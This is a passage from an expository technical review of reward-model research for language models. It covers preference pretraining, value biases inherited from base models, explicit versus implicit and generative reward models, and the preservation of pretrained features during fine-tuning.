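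They then collected about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs and trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, using each pair once. The Bradley–Terry loss on test data followed different patterns depending on the kind of test:

- On tests with deliberately planted flaws, such as factual errors or fluent but off-topic answers, the loss fell as a power law at every model size.
- On questions with a verifiable answer, the 1.5-billion-parameter model did not improve on any test set. The 7-billion-parameter model improved on some and got worse on others, including graduate-level science. Only the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all of them.
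- On tests of subjective preference, including votes from Chatbot Arena, more data brought no steady improvement at any size.

A change in how the models treated length may explain part of the last result. Forum users tend to prefer longer answers. Early in training, the models ranked 82% of held-out pairs correctly when the chosen answer was the longer one, but only 57% when it was the shorter one. With more data, accuracy stayed roughly level on the first group and kept rising on the second, so the models were gradually relying less on length. Many chatbot users and AI judges also favour longer answers, so when a reward model stops doing so, its rankings will match theirs less often. When Wang, Lin and colleagues corrected for length and formatting, the largest model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on most of the subjective tests. But accuracy still did not improve with more training data,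 and they do not identify the reason.

They also tested whether the extra stage helps a reward model that later trains on ordinary preference data. The table gives accuracy for the 72-billion-parameter model without and with the extra stage, after their correction for style. OffsetBias is a set of well-written but wrong or irrelevant answers.

| Test | 7,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs |
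|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, maths | 69.9 → 77.2 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 79.4 → 83.0 |
| RM-Bench, code | 60.8 → 69.3 | 67.3 → 70.2 | 72.2 → 73.5 |
| PPE, user votes | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 68.1 → 68.9 |
| OffsetBias | 83.1 → 89.8 | 87.3 → 88.1 | 87.9 → 87.5 |

A model trained on the forum data plus 7,000 labelled pairs did nearly as well on maths as one trained on 800,000 pairs without the forum data. The benefit of the forum data shrinks as the labelled set grows, and on OffsetBias it is gone by 800,000 pairs. The paper's headline percentages are relative, so the absolute gains are smaller. For example, the 14% gain on code with 7,000 pairs is a rise of about 8.5 percentage points.

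*WorldPM* suggests that its 72-billion-parameter model found a more general representation of preference after about 12.6 million pairs, when its training loss dropped suddenly and its gradients spiked. This claim deserves less weight because the drop happened in one training run and the researchers did not examine the hidden states before and after it.

### Pretraining without any preferences

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces POLAR, a method that pretrains reward models without using human preferences, including those expressed in forum votes. POLAR teaches a model to recognise whether two responses came from the same language model.

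They assembled a pool of varied language models and sampled responses from them. Each training example has a prompt, two responses from one model and a third response from another. The reward model takes in a prompt and two responses at once, and outputs one score for the pair. The Bradley–Terry loss pushes the score of the pair from the same source above the score of the mixed pair:

loss = −log σ( r(x, a₁, a₂) − r(x, a₁, b) )

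Here a₁ and a₂ come from the same language model and b from a different one. Nobody has to judge which response is better, so the data can grow as fast as the models can generate it. In a short fine-tuning stage, annotators then rank three responses to a prompt. The best response serves as a reference, and the loss trains the reward model to score the second-best as more similar to the reference than the worst. When used, the reward model needs a reference answer for every prompt and scores each candidate by its similarity to that answer.

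Loss on held-out data fell smoothly with scale. Across five models of 50 million to 1 billion parameters, it followed 0.9 · N^(−0.0425), where N is the number of parameters, so a model ten times larger would have about 9% lower loss. Ten times more compute lowers the loss by about 8%. This loss measures how well a model tells sources apart, which is only indirectly related to human preference. The full-size versions, with 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters, scored about the same on preference tests, though policies trained with the larger one were better.

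On those tests, POLAR-7B scored 81.0% on science and engineering questions, compared with 54.8% for the best existing reward model. But the tests supplied the top-ranked response as a reference, and the task was to pick the better of the next two. Dou and colleagues also tried adding the reference to the other models' prompts and reported whichever result was higher, but those models weren't trained to use one. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of pretraining with the effect of having a reference.

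To separate the two, the researchers ran an experiment with parts of the method removed. They trained the same policy, the 8-billion-parameter model InternLM3, against different reward models and averaged its scores on 20 benchmarks. Before this training, the policy averaged 56.5.

| Reward model | 1.8 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, without reference answers | 57.6 | 59.7 |
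| With reference answers, without POLAR pretraining | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| Full POLAR | 62.6 | 63.2 |

Pretraining added about 3 points to the policy's average score at the smaller model size and 2.4 at the larger. The version without pretraining was competitive on the preference tests, so much of POLAR's large lead on those tests probably came from the references. The benefit of pretraining was clearer in the trained policies, so measuring only pairwise accuracy would have missed it.

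### Signals of correctness in ordinary language models

If a little preference data is enough to train a good reward model, the backbone may already contain something close to a score. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for such a score in language models not trained as reward models. They use "reward" to mean whether the model's own answer turns out to be correct, which is narrower than human preference.

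Xu and colleagues trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from a hidden state whether the model would reach a correct answer. They trained it so that its estimate at each token matched its estimate at the next, and its final estimate matched the actual result. They then removed the probe's inputs one after another, starting with those that had the smallest weights. The predictions stayed about as good with less than 1% of the inputs left, which is a few dozen in a hidden state of several thousand numbers. They call these remaining entries value neurons.

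To test whether the language model itself relies on these value neurons, they set them to zero in a single layer, where they made up 1% of the entries. The model, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, normally solved 75.2% of a set of maths problems. With the value neurons zeroed, it solved 20.3%, averaged over four layers tested separately. Zeroing the same number of random entries left accuracy at 74.6%. Factual recall, checked in one layer, barely changed, so the damage was not simply a general breakdown.

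They found a related set of entries that track surprise, and named them dopamine neurons after the brain cells that signal unexpected rewards. These entries predict how much a paragraph of reasoning has raised or lowered the chance of a correct answer. When they used these predictions to choose among four candidate continuations at each step, accuracy on the same maths problems averaged 72.3% across three models, compared with 66.1% for random choice and 67.3% for the best alternative.

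The value neurons are weaker predictors before the model starts writing. Their average AUROC across four models and two benchmarks was 0.67, compared with 0.62 for question length alone. Xu and colleagues call the removal experiments preliminary, partly because the chosen entries may overlap with entries that have unusually large values, and zeroing those could damage any computation. Most of the models had also undergone instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, so the results can't establish that pretraining alone produced the signal. The results do make it plausible that a reward model for maths or code begins with a usable estimate of correctness, but they provide no such evidence for tone, tact or helpfulness.

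### Values that come with the base model

A reward model also inherits preferences from its backbone that are not in the labels. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured some of these preferences in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, using exhaustive token search. They give a reward model a question that one word can answer, score every token in its vocabulary as the reply, and rank the tokens. Because the search covers the whole vocabulary, it always finds the highest-scoring one-token reply.

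An earlier study with this method included two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. When the prompt was to name the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

To test whether this pattern was general, Christian and colleagues took ten leading reward models from RewardBench, four based on Gemma and six on Llama, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They wrote 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They took the words from a dictionary that psychologists had compiled to measure two broad human concerns, agency and communion. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "skills", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "love"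 and "friends".

On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the negative prompts, as expected if the rankings reflect what each model scores as good. The group averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d = 0.40–0.43). If the rankings followed bell curves, a random draw from the higher group would rank above one from the lower group about 61% of the time. The difference is consistent, but the two groups overlap a great deal.

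The difference is easier to see among the highest-scoring tokens, which matter most when a policy is optimised for high scores. On average, the top ten tokens included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models. The Llama-based models therefore still ranked more communion words than agency words in the top ten, but they favoured agency more than the Gemma-based models did.

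The researchers repeated the test with a dictionary of moral terms. On positive prompts, Llama-based models gave higher scores to words about authority and fairness, and Gemma-based models gave higher scores to words about care, loyalty and sanctity. On negative prompts, the difference clearly reversed only for care. For authority, loyalty and sanctity it stayed in the same direction, so those models may score such words higher whatever the question. The evidence for agency and communion is stronger.

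### Tracing the difference to pretraining

Ten published reward models aren't enough to determine where the difference comes from, because they come from only five developers and the three largest are all based on Gemma. Christian and colleagues therefore computed the probability that two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, assign to each word as the answer to the same prompts. Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, with the same reversal on negative prompts. This held for both the instruction-tuned versions and the versions that had only been pretrained, before any preference data was used.

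They also compared whole vocabularies, by treating the difference between two language models as a reward. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the optimal model gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model multiplied by e raised to a multiple of the reward. Solving for the reward that would turn the first model into the second gives log q − log p, up to a constant and a scale factor, where p and q are a token's probabilities under the first and second models.

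In practice this raw difference gives absurd results for rare tokens. If a token's probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million, its log difference is 6.9, although neither model would ever produce it. A word that goes from 10% to 50% gets only 1.6. The researchers corrected for this by weighting the difference by the token's average probability under the two models:

score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

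The common word now scores 0.48 and the rare token about 0.000003. As a check, Gemma was fine-tuned to answer with ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience", and the weighted score recovered all ten.

With Gemma 2 2B as the first model and Llama 3.2 3B as the second, "Freedom" scored highest of about 85,000 tokens and "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting token. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 models with Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The gap mostly widened with size, so larger base models are unlikely to eliminate it.

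### How much preference data it takes to change them

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models so that only the base model differed. They started from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the Bradley–Terry loss and LoRA with identical settings. They trained on either 77,000 Skywork pairs or subsets of Unified-Feedback with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and repeated the token search for "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

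In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed during training. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors", while the Llama-based model did the opposite. The rankings settled about a third of the way through training, before the gap had closed. One likely reason the gap remained is that ordinary preference pairs seldom depend on whether love matters more than freedom. When the labels contain little information about a question, the loss does little to change the model's initial answer.

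More data narrowed the difference between Llama and Gemma. Comparing the finished models, the researchers estimate that the difference fades with roughly 100,000 pairs or more, though this estimate is specific to one prompt, two concerns and two small base models. LoRA may also have helped the difference persist, because it restricts how far training can move the weights, but the study includes no matching runs with full fine-tuning.

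Reward models built on a third base model, Qwen2.5-3B, did not follow the pattern. They favoured communion even more strongly than those built on Gemma. In the Skywork runs, the gap between Qwen and Llama did not narrow and may have widened, and it remained with 106,000 Unified-Feedback pairs. The researchers call this part exploratory and say that even more data might close the gap.

Nearly all the evidence from these experiments concerns one-word replies, though the earlier study found similar patterns in somewhat longer ones. The researchers also did not train policies against the reward models, so the effect on a chatbot's answers is only inferred from the scores. If the effect does carry over, the usual KL penalty would not remove it, because the policy's starting model has leanings of its own and the reward model adds those of its backbone.

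Christian and colleagues included two finished reward models by Yang and colleagues, one based on Llama and one on Gemma. Both are generalizable reward models (GRMs), which train with the added text-generation loss. They had trained on more than 630,000 pairs, the largest dataset in the comparison and about six times the amount at which the other models' difference faded, but they still showed a striking gap between agency and communion.

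The text-generation loss could be responsible for the gap, since a method that protects pretrained features might also protect pretrained values. Christian and colleagues consider this conceivable but say that confirming it would take more targeted experiments. The GRMs also learned from a different mixture of data and had a second round of training on Skywork pairs, and either difference could have affected the gap. A controlled test would train each base model twice on the same pairs, with and without the text-generation loss, and compare the gaps.

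## Does it matter whether the reward is read from hidden states or from token probabilities?

Every language model assigns a probability to any response, and preference training can turn those probabilities into scores, making the model an implicit reward model. An explicit reward model computes its score by applying a reward head to a hidden state. The two can have the same backbone, training pairs and loss, but they often rank unfamiliar responses differently.

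### Two ways to compute a score

The explicit reward is the weighted sum introduced earlier, r = u·h. The implicit reward is

r(x, y) = β ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained language model gives response y to prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is its probability under a reference model, and β is a positive constant. The reference is usually the same language model before preference training. With β = 0.1, a response that is twice as probable under the trained model as under the reference scores 0.1 × ln 2 ≈ 0.07, and one that is half as probable scores about −0.07.

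The formula comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a 2023 method that trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It uses the same log ratio that Christian and colleagues used to compare language models. It gives the reward that would turn π_ref into π under a KL penalty with weight β, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the Bradley–Terry loss subtracts one score from the other, so DPO can minimise this loss with the implicit reward in place of u·h. The trained policy can then also serve as a reward model, and some developers use it to label new pairs.

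An explicit model multiplies only the last hidden state by u. An implicit model multiplies the hidden state before each response token by the unembedding matrix, which has a row of weights for every token in the vocabulary. This gives raw scores called logits, which the model converts into next-token probabilities. The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so every token contributes to the implicit reward.

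### The accuracy gap

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared explicit and implicit reward models on three backbones, Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained each model on one of three preference datasets and tested it on that dataset and five others. The explicit model was more accurate in only 52% of the experiments on familiar data, but in more than 90% of those on unfamiliar data. The implicit models were 3 percentage points less accurate on average, and 7 at most.

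The average gap was 3.7 points for Gemma-2B, 1.4 for Gemma-7B and 3.2 for Mistral-7B, so a larger backbone does not reliably close it. Lin and colleagues also changed the prompts and the responses separately, and the explicit model did better both times. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles that the same annotators had judged. To change the responses, they kept the prompts and used responses from a different language model.

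In one exception, Gemma-2B models trained on Chatbot Arena conversations scored 73.6% on RewardBench's reasoning questions with the implicit reward and 62.0% with the explicit one. With the other two training sets, the explicit model scored higher on the same questions.

The gap carried over to the trained policy. The researchers sampled eight responses per prompt, used a reward model to pick the best and worst, trained the policy on those pairs with DPO, and repeated the process. After two rounds, the policy beat GPT-4's answers 13.9% of the time with explicit labels and 11.1% with implicit ones, up from 10.1% at the start of this stage.

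### Does judging require learning to generate?

One proposed explanation for the gap is that the task is harder for an implicit model. Raising a response's reward means raising its probability, so the model seems to have to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. For many tasks, writing a correct answer is much harder than checking one.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove that a language model can rank answers accurately even if it rarely generates correct ones. The implicit reward measures a response's probability relative to the reference model, so a model can rank every correct answer above every wrong one by raising the probabilities of all the correct ones by the same factor. To get a margin of δ between right and wrong answers, the total probability of a correct answer needs to rise by at most a factor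 of e^(δ/β). If δ equals β, the factor is about 2.7. A language model that wrote a correct answer once in a billion attempts could then rank all the answers correctly while still writing a correct one less than three times in a billion.

The proof shows that such a model exists, but not that training would produce it. The researchers therefore tried a task whose answers are much easier to check than to generate, finding a Hamiltonian cycle. This is a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start, and no known method finds one efficiently in every large network. They trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on 1,000 networks of ten points, each paired with a valid route as the chosen response and an invalid one as the rejected response.

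On 200 new networks, the implicit model ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly and the explicit one 98.0%. When the researchers asked the implicit model to write a route for each training and test network, it produced no valid ones. If judging routes required learning to generate them, its accuracy should have been lower. Implicit models might still face an extra burden on other tasks, but this result removes the main reason to expect one.

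Razin and colleagues also tested two smaller differences between explicit and implicit reward models. They gave an explicit model the average of the response's hidden states instead of only the last, and they removed the reference model from an implicit one. Neither difference explained the gap.

### How one update affects other responses

Their own explanation starts from a single training step. To keep the algebra manageable, they assume that the hidden states stay fixed, so that an explicit model trains only u and an implicit model trains only the unembedding matrix. After an explicit model trains on one pair, its score for any other response changes by

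change = ηg · ⟨h_new, h_chosen − h_rejected⟩

The angle brackets denote the dot product, η is the learning rate (not the KL coefficient, as it was earlier), and g is the probability the model currently gives to the wrong ranking.

Suppose hidden states have two entries, with h_chosen = (2, 1) and h_rejected = (1, 2), so their difference is (1, −1). If u starts at zero, both responses score 0 and g is 0.5. With η = 0.1, ηg is 0.05.

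| Response | Hidden state | Dot product with (1, −1) | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | (2, 1) | 1 | +0.05 |
| Paraphrase of chosen | (1.9, 1.2) | 0.7 | +0.035 |
| Rejected | (1, 2) | −1 | −0.05 |
| Paraphrase of rejected | (0.9, 1.8) | −0.9 | −0.045 |

The explicit model's rewards for the paraphrases move in the right direction even though it has not trained on them. A paraphrase's wording affects its reward only through the hidden states, so this works only if the backbone gives the paraphrase a hidden state close to the original's. The explicit model's advantage therefore depends on its representation.

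Suppose a prompt asks whether the reader agrees with a statement, and an implicit model assigns probability 0.4 to "yes", 0.3 to "no", 0.2 to "sure" and 0.1 to "never". The chosen response is "yes" and the rejected one is "no". A training step changes only the rows of the unembedding matrix for those two words. Suppose it raises the logit of "yes" by 0.01 and lowers that of "no" by the same amount.

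Probabilities must sum to 1, so each word's log-probability changes by its logit change minus the probability-weighted average change, which is 0.4 × 0.01 − 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.001. That gives +0.009 for "yes", −0.011 for "no", and −0.001 for both "sure" and "never". The implicit reward of "sure" has fallen, although it means the same as the chosen response, "yes". If "no" had been more probable than "yes", the rewards of "sure" and "never" would both have risen. In either case, the two rewards change by the same amount, so the model learns nothing about which of these words is better.

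Longer responses follow the same logic. The change in an implicit reward is a sum over every pairing of a token in the new response with a token in the chosen one, minus the same sum for the rejected one. Each term is the dot product of the hidden states before the two tokens, multiplied by a coefficient

ρ = s − p₁ − p₂ + q

where s is 1 if the tokens are identical and 0 otherwise, p₁ is the new token's probability in the chosen token's context, p₂ is the chosen token's probability in the new token's context, and q measures how much the two next-token distributions overlap. For identical tokens ρ is positive, and similar hidden states raise the new response's reward. For different tokens that would each fit in the other's place, as synonyms do, ρ tends to be negative, and similar hidden states push the reward down.

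### A case where implicit models cannot generalise

Razin and colleagues prove a version of this, assuming that hidden states stay fixed, every training response is one token long, both kinds of model can fit the training pairs perfectly, and the learning rate is small enough. Each response in the test pairs is a single token that never appeared as a training response.

Under these conditions, the implicit model's accuracy on the test pairs is exactly 50% throughout training, and better hidden states would not change this. Every implicit reward starts at 0 because the model and its reference start out identical. Training always changes the rewards of two unseen tokens by the same amount, so they stay tied, and a tie counts as half right.

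The head u* has the smallest weights of any head that separates each training pair by a margin of at least 1. The explicit model eventually ranks correctly every test pair that u* ranks correctly. The theorem doesn't guarantee that u* does well on new tokens, which depends on whether the backbone arranges good and bad responses along a consistent direction.

The assumptions are restrictive because real responses have many tokens and share most of them with the training data, and training normally changes the backbone. The result also applies only to new responses. Earlier theoretical work that the researchers cite found that implicit models can generalise well to new prompts when the responses are the same as in training.

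### Tests with reworded responses

The experiments dropped those assumptions and trained all the weights. The first used 80 prompts asking whether a language model agreed with a statement. The chosen responses expressed agreement in one of four fixed wordings, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and the rejected ones disagreed, as in "My judgement: no". The explicit and implicit models both ranked these responses perfectly, on training prompts and new ones. The researchers then replaced the responses with paraphrases, such as "My response would be absolutely" and "I lean toward nope". The explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit models scored about 2%, averaged over four backbones.

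A model that had learned nothing about the paraphrases would score about 50%, so 2% means the implicit models almost always preferred the wrong one. The choice of phrases probably contributed, because both agreeing paraphrases begin with "My", as do two of the four rejected responses in training. Lowering the probability of that opening would also lower the reward of the agreeing paraphrases. This is the kind of token-level error that the theory predicts, but with so few phrases, the size of the effect is weak evidence of how large it would be in ordinary text.

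For a more realistic test, they trained six backbones of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset. GPT-4.1 then paraphrased the test responses and translated them into French and Spanish. The table also includes a simple generative model, whose score is the probability it gives to "Yes" when asked whether a response is correct. The figures are average accuracy in per cent.

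| Test set | Explicit | Implicit | Generative (yes/no) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | 71.4 |
| Paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 66.7 |
| French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 66.0 |
| Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 67.2 |
| RewardBench, maths | 51.3 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 56.5 |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 78.6 |

Explicit models were more accurate on all four chat sets, and their scores were further apart, which can also matter for training a policy. But paraphrasing lowered accuracy by about the same amount for both kinds, 6.5 points for explicit models and 6.7 for implicit ones, and translation lowered it more for explicit models. The implicit models were already 10.6 points behind on the original wording. Razin and colleagues reply that ordinary test responses also involve a change of wording, since they are similar in meaning to the training responses but use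 different tokens. That is plausible, but it means these results are consistent with the theory and only a weak test of it.

The small training set may have widened the gap on familiar data, because a model trained on fewer wordings will encounter more new ones in the test. When Lin and colleagues trained on the much larger full UltraFeedback dataset, explicit models led by under 3 points on two backbones and tied on the third.

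After chat training, implicit models did as well as explicit ones or better on maths and code. When the researchers trained on 1,000 maths pairs from RewardMATH instead, the order on RewardBench's maths questions reversed, with explicit models scoring 98.8% and implicit ones 51.5%. Implicit models still led on code, by 74.0% to 60.4%. The better choice therefore depends on how the test data differ from the training data. Razin and colleagues leave open why implicit models do well in new domains, and nobody else has explained it.

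On a more recent benchmark, an explicit reward model judged style better than an implicit one. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, wrote four responses to each task in different styles, and prompts that each called for one of those responses. Of two published models with the same backbone, Tülu 3's explicit reward model ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly and its DPO policy ranked 55.4%. Rewording the prompts affected implicit models about as much as explicit ones. The two implicit models in the main comparison gave the same ranking under all three wordings for 56% and 59% of tasks, compared with 49% to 60% for five explicit models. This is consistent with the theory, because rewording a prompt leaves the response's tokens unchanged.

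### Generative reward models

A generative reward model also reads its score from token probabilities, but from those of its verdict and not those of the response. In the yes/no version, the unembedding matrix has a row of weights for "Yes" and another for "No", and

ln( P(Yes) / P(No) ) = (U_Yes − U_No) · h

where h is the hidden state after the question. This has the same form as an explicit reward, with U_Yes − U_No as the head. The response's tokens affect the verdict only through h, so the problem with synonyms does not arise. In the experiments above, the yes/no models also scored 100% on the agreement paraphrases, and on chat they behaved much more like explicit models than implicit ones.

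This head starts from pretrained weights that already give "Yes" and "No" a meaning, whereas the head of an ordinary explicit model starts from random weights. It may therefore distort the backbone's features less early in training, though none of these experiments isolates that effect.

Other generative models read two responses together and answer "A" or "B". In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained a generative model of this type and an explicit scalar model with a reward head on the same 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. Neither model wrote any reasoning. The first two rows below compare them on an 8-billion-parameter backbone.

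| Model | Unified-Feedback (in-distribution) | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| Generative | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| GRAM | 70.4 | 85.1 | 85.4 |

The scalar model was better on familiar data and the generative model on unfamiliar data. The same happened with a 3-billion-parameter backbone, although the gap on HHH-Alignment shrank to about 1 point. The researchers suggest that judging two responses in one text is harder, which discourages overfitting. Their comparison can't confirm this, because the generative model differs from the scalar one both in taking the two responses as input together and in keeping the pretrained output layer.

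GRAM, their full method, adds two things. Before learning any preferences, the model trains on writing pairs of responses to a prompt. Then, during preference training, label smoothing sets the target probability of the correct verdict to 90% instead of 100%. With d for the logit of the correct letter minus that of the wrong one, the loss becomes

loss = −log σ(d) + 0.1 · d

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, and the second penalises large gaps. Their sum is lowest at d = 2.2, so training no longer widens the gap indefinitely. Smoothing alone raised the generative model's RewardBench score only from 80.0% to 80.7%, so most of GRAM's improvement depended on the extra training stage.

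The researchers also used the models to select responses in best-of-n sampling, then scored those responses with a separately trained reward model. When the other models made the selections, scores began to fall at a KL divergence of about 3, or about 54 samples. With GRAM, there was no such decline up to the limit of 244 samples.

### Does written reasoning help?

Many generative models write out an analysis before giving a verdict. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) rates generative models as usually better than scalar ones on out-of-distribution data. Its direct comparisons come from two papers that built both kinds on the same base model and compared them on reasoning tasks. In one, using a generative model to choose among 16 answers to each grade-school maths problem gave 93.4% accuracy, compared with 91.0% for a scalar model.

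Related evidence comes from value models, which predict partway through a response how much reward it will eventually earn. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) trained a generative and a scalar version on maths problems. The generative version's squared error was modestly lower than the scalar version's on familiar problems, and less than half as large on AIME24, a set of harder competition problems.

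RMGAP instead favours scalar models. The best one, with 8 billion parameters, ranked 70.0% of pairs correctly and kept its ranking across reworded prompts for 58.0% of tasks. Qwen3-235B, a general language model about 30 times larger, was almost as accurate at 69.8% when asked to rank all four responses, but kept its ranking for only 16.3% of tasks. Zhou and Li prompted general-purpose language models, whereas the scalar models had been trained on preferences. The results therefore show a weakness of prompted ranking, but not of every generative reward model.

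A scalar model can also improve a lot without changing how it produces a score. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* reports that the second-generation Skywork model built on Qwen3-8B scores 82.6% on RM-Bench, compared with 72.1% for an earlier Skywork model of the same size. Both use a reward head, but the newer one has a different backbone and far more training data. That 10-point difference is larger than the gap between scalar and generative models in the GRAM experiment, so comparisons between published models are weak evidence about the effect of the head.

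Reward models that rank responses more accurately have not always produced better policies. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a scalar and a generative reward model on the same data and backbone. The generative model was clearly better on RM-Bench and another ranking benchmark, but most of its advantage disappeared when its verdict probabilities were used as rewards in reinforcement learning. After writing out its reasoning, a model tends to put nearly all the probability on one verdict, so a slightly better response and a much better one can both score close to 1.

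One remedy is to use only the generative model's verdicts. The model compares the policy's responses with each other, and each response gets a reward proportional to its number of wins. This raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, from 35.8% to 41.3%.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares judges that reason first with judges that answer immediately. Reasoning improved accuracy on fixed test sets, but in seven of eight matched training runs, the answer-only judge produced the better policy according to a gold judge. At the best point in each run, the policies trained with answer-only judges led by an average of 126 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings, equivalent to winning about 67% of direct comparisons. They also lost less of their peak rating by the end of training.

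Part of that lead may reflect overoptimisation. In one of the answer-only runs, 94% of the policy's responses at its peak began with the same line. A gold judge biased towards a stock opening would score these responses highly even if people found the repetition tiresome.

### The cost of a written verdict

Scoring eight responses with a reward head takes eight passes through the backbone and generates no text. Comparing every pair of the eight takes 28 judgements, each of which may include a long analysis, and majority voting over repeated judgements multiplies the total. Wang, Zhu and colleagues instead compare each response with a few fixed reference answers, which would take 16 judgements with two references.

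Other methods write an analysis only when it seems necessary. *Reason Only When Needed* runs the model five times in parallel and uses an agreement threshold of 80% to decide whether to reason at length. The agreement check itself adds less than 5% to the time of a single generation. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* combines a quick scalar score with written reasoning in one model to save tokens.

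## Does preserving pretrained features improve generalisation?

Training on preference pairs changes the hidden states from which an explicit reward model computes its score. Some change is necessary, because a model with a frozen backbone performs worse than one whose backbone is trained when labels are plentiful. But training may also damage features that the model would need on unfamiliar text. Researchers have tried to prevent this by using the hidden states for a second training task or by penalising changes to them. The theory behind both approaches comes from image classification.

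### How fine-tuning distorts features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compares full fine-tuning of a pretrained image model with linear probing, which trains only a linear head on a frozen backbone. It tests both on ten distribution shifts, including one where models trained on satellite images of North America are tested on images of Africa and Europe. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

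| Method | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

A small example shows how fine-tuning can do worse on unfamiliar data. Suppose an input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂. Pretraining has produced the ideal feature, x₁ + x₂, so the head only has to multiply it by 2. In every training example, x₂ is 0.

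Linear probing keeps the feature fixed and learns a head weight of 2, which gives the correct output for every input. Fine-tuning starts with an untrained head weight, say 0, and adjusts the head and the feature together. x₂ is always 0 in the training data, so fine-tuning never changes the feature's weight on x₂, but the weight on x₁ grows along with the head. With very small steps, training ends with a head weight of about 1.25 and a feature of about 1.6x₁ + x₂. The model then predicts 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which fits the training data perfectly but is wrong whenever x₂ is not 0.

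Stopping early would not help, because the head's weight climbs from 0 to 1.25 and never reaches 2. Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that in two-layer linear networks with good enough pretrained features, fine-tuning from a random head has some error on unfamiliar inputs at every point in training. In their experiments with deep networks, they chose the stopping point using the out-of-distribution test data, but fine-tuning still averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

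Their remedy is to train the head first and then the whole network. In the example, the head would already be at 2 when fine-tuning began, leaving no error to correct, so the feature would not change. On a dataset of animal photographs, this method moved the features less than a tenth as far as ordinary fine-tuning did. As the theory predicts, ordinary fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images further than those of unfamiliar ones, but only by about 13%.

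The theory applies when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large. Fine-tuning beat linear probing on the two test sets that closely resembled their training data, and it could also do so when the pretrained features were weaker.

Reward models may not meet the condition that pretrained features are good. Frozen language-model features support only a rough judgement of quality, so fine-tuning can help more than it did with these image models. In the GRAM experiments, Wang and colleagues froze some of the backbone's weights while training a scalar reward model on 400,000 pairs. With an 8-billion-parameter backbone, accuracy on HHH-Alignment rose from 76.0% to 77.5%, but accuracy on familiar data fell by 2.7 points. With a 3-billion-parameter backbone, accuracy fell on both HHH-Alignment (by 8.6 points) and familiar data. Freezing weights is therefore unreliable, and most work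 on reward models has looked for ways to let the backbone change without losing useful features.

### GRM: keeping the ability to write

Yang and colleagues designed the generalizable reward model (GRM) to prevent feature distortion. Its reward head and the original next-token layer, or language head, use the same hidden states. Training combines a ranking loss with a text-generation loss, whose weight is α. A change to the backbone that improves the ranking but makes text generation much worse can therefore raise the total loss. Scoring a response does not require the language head.

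They tried three versions of the text-generation loss:

- The DPO loss trains the language head as an implicit reward model, with the original model as its reference.
- A reduced DPO loss leaves out the original model, which saves memory.
- The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss raises the probability of the chosen response and ignores the rejected one.

With 400,000 training pairs, the three versions scored within a point of each other on all three main tests. With 40,000 pairs, the SFT version scored 78.7% on HHH-Alignment, the reduced DPO version 76.6% and the full DPO version 71.6%. The SFT version also needs the least computation, and the researchers made it their default.

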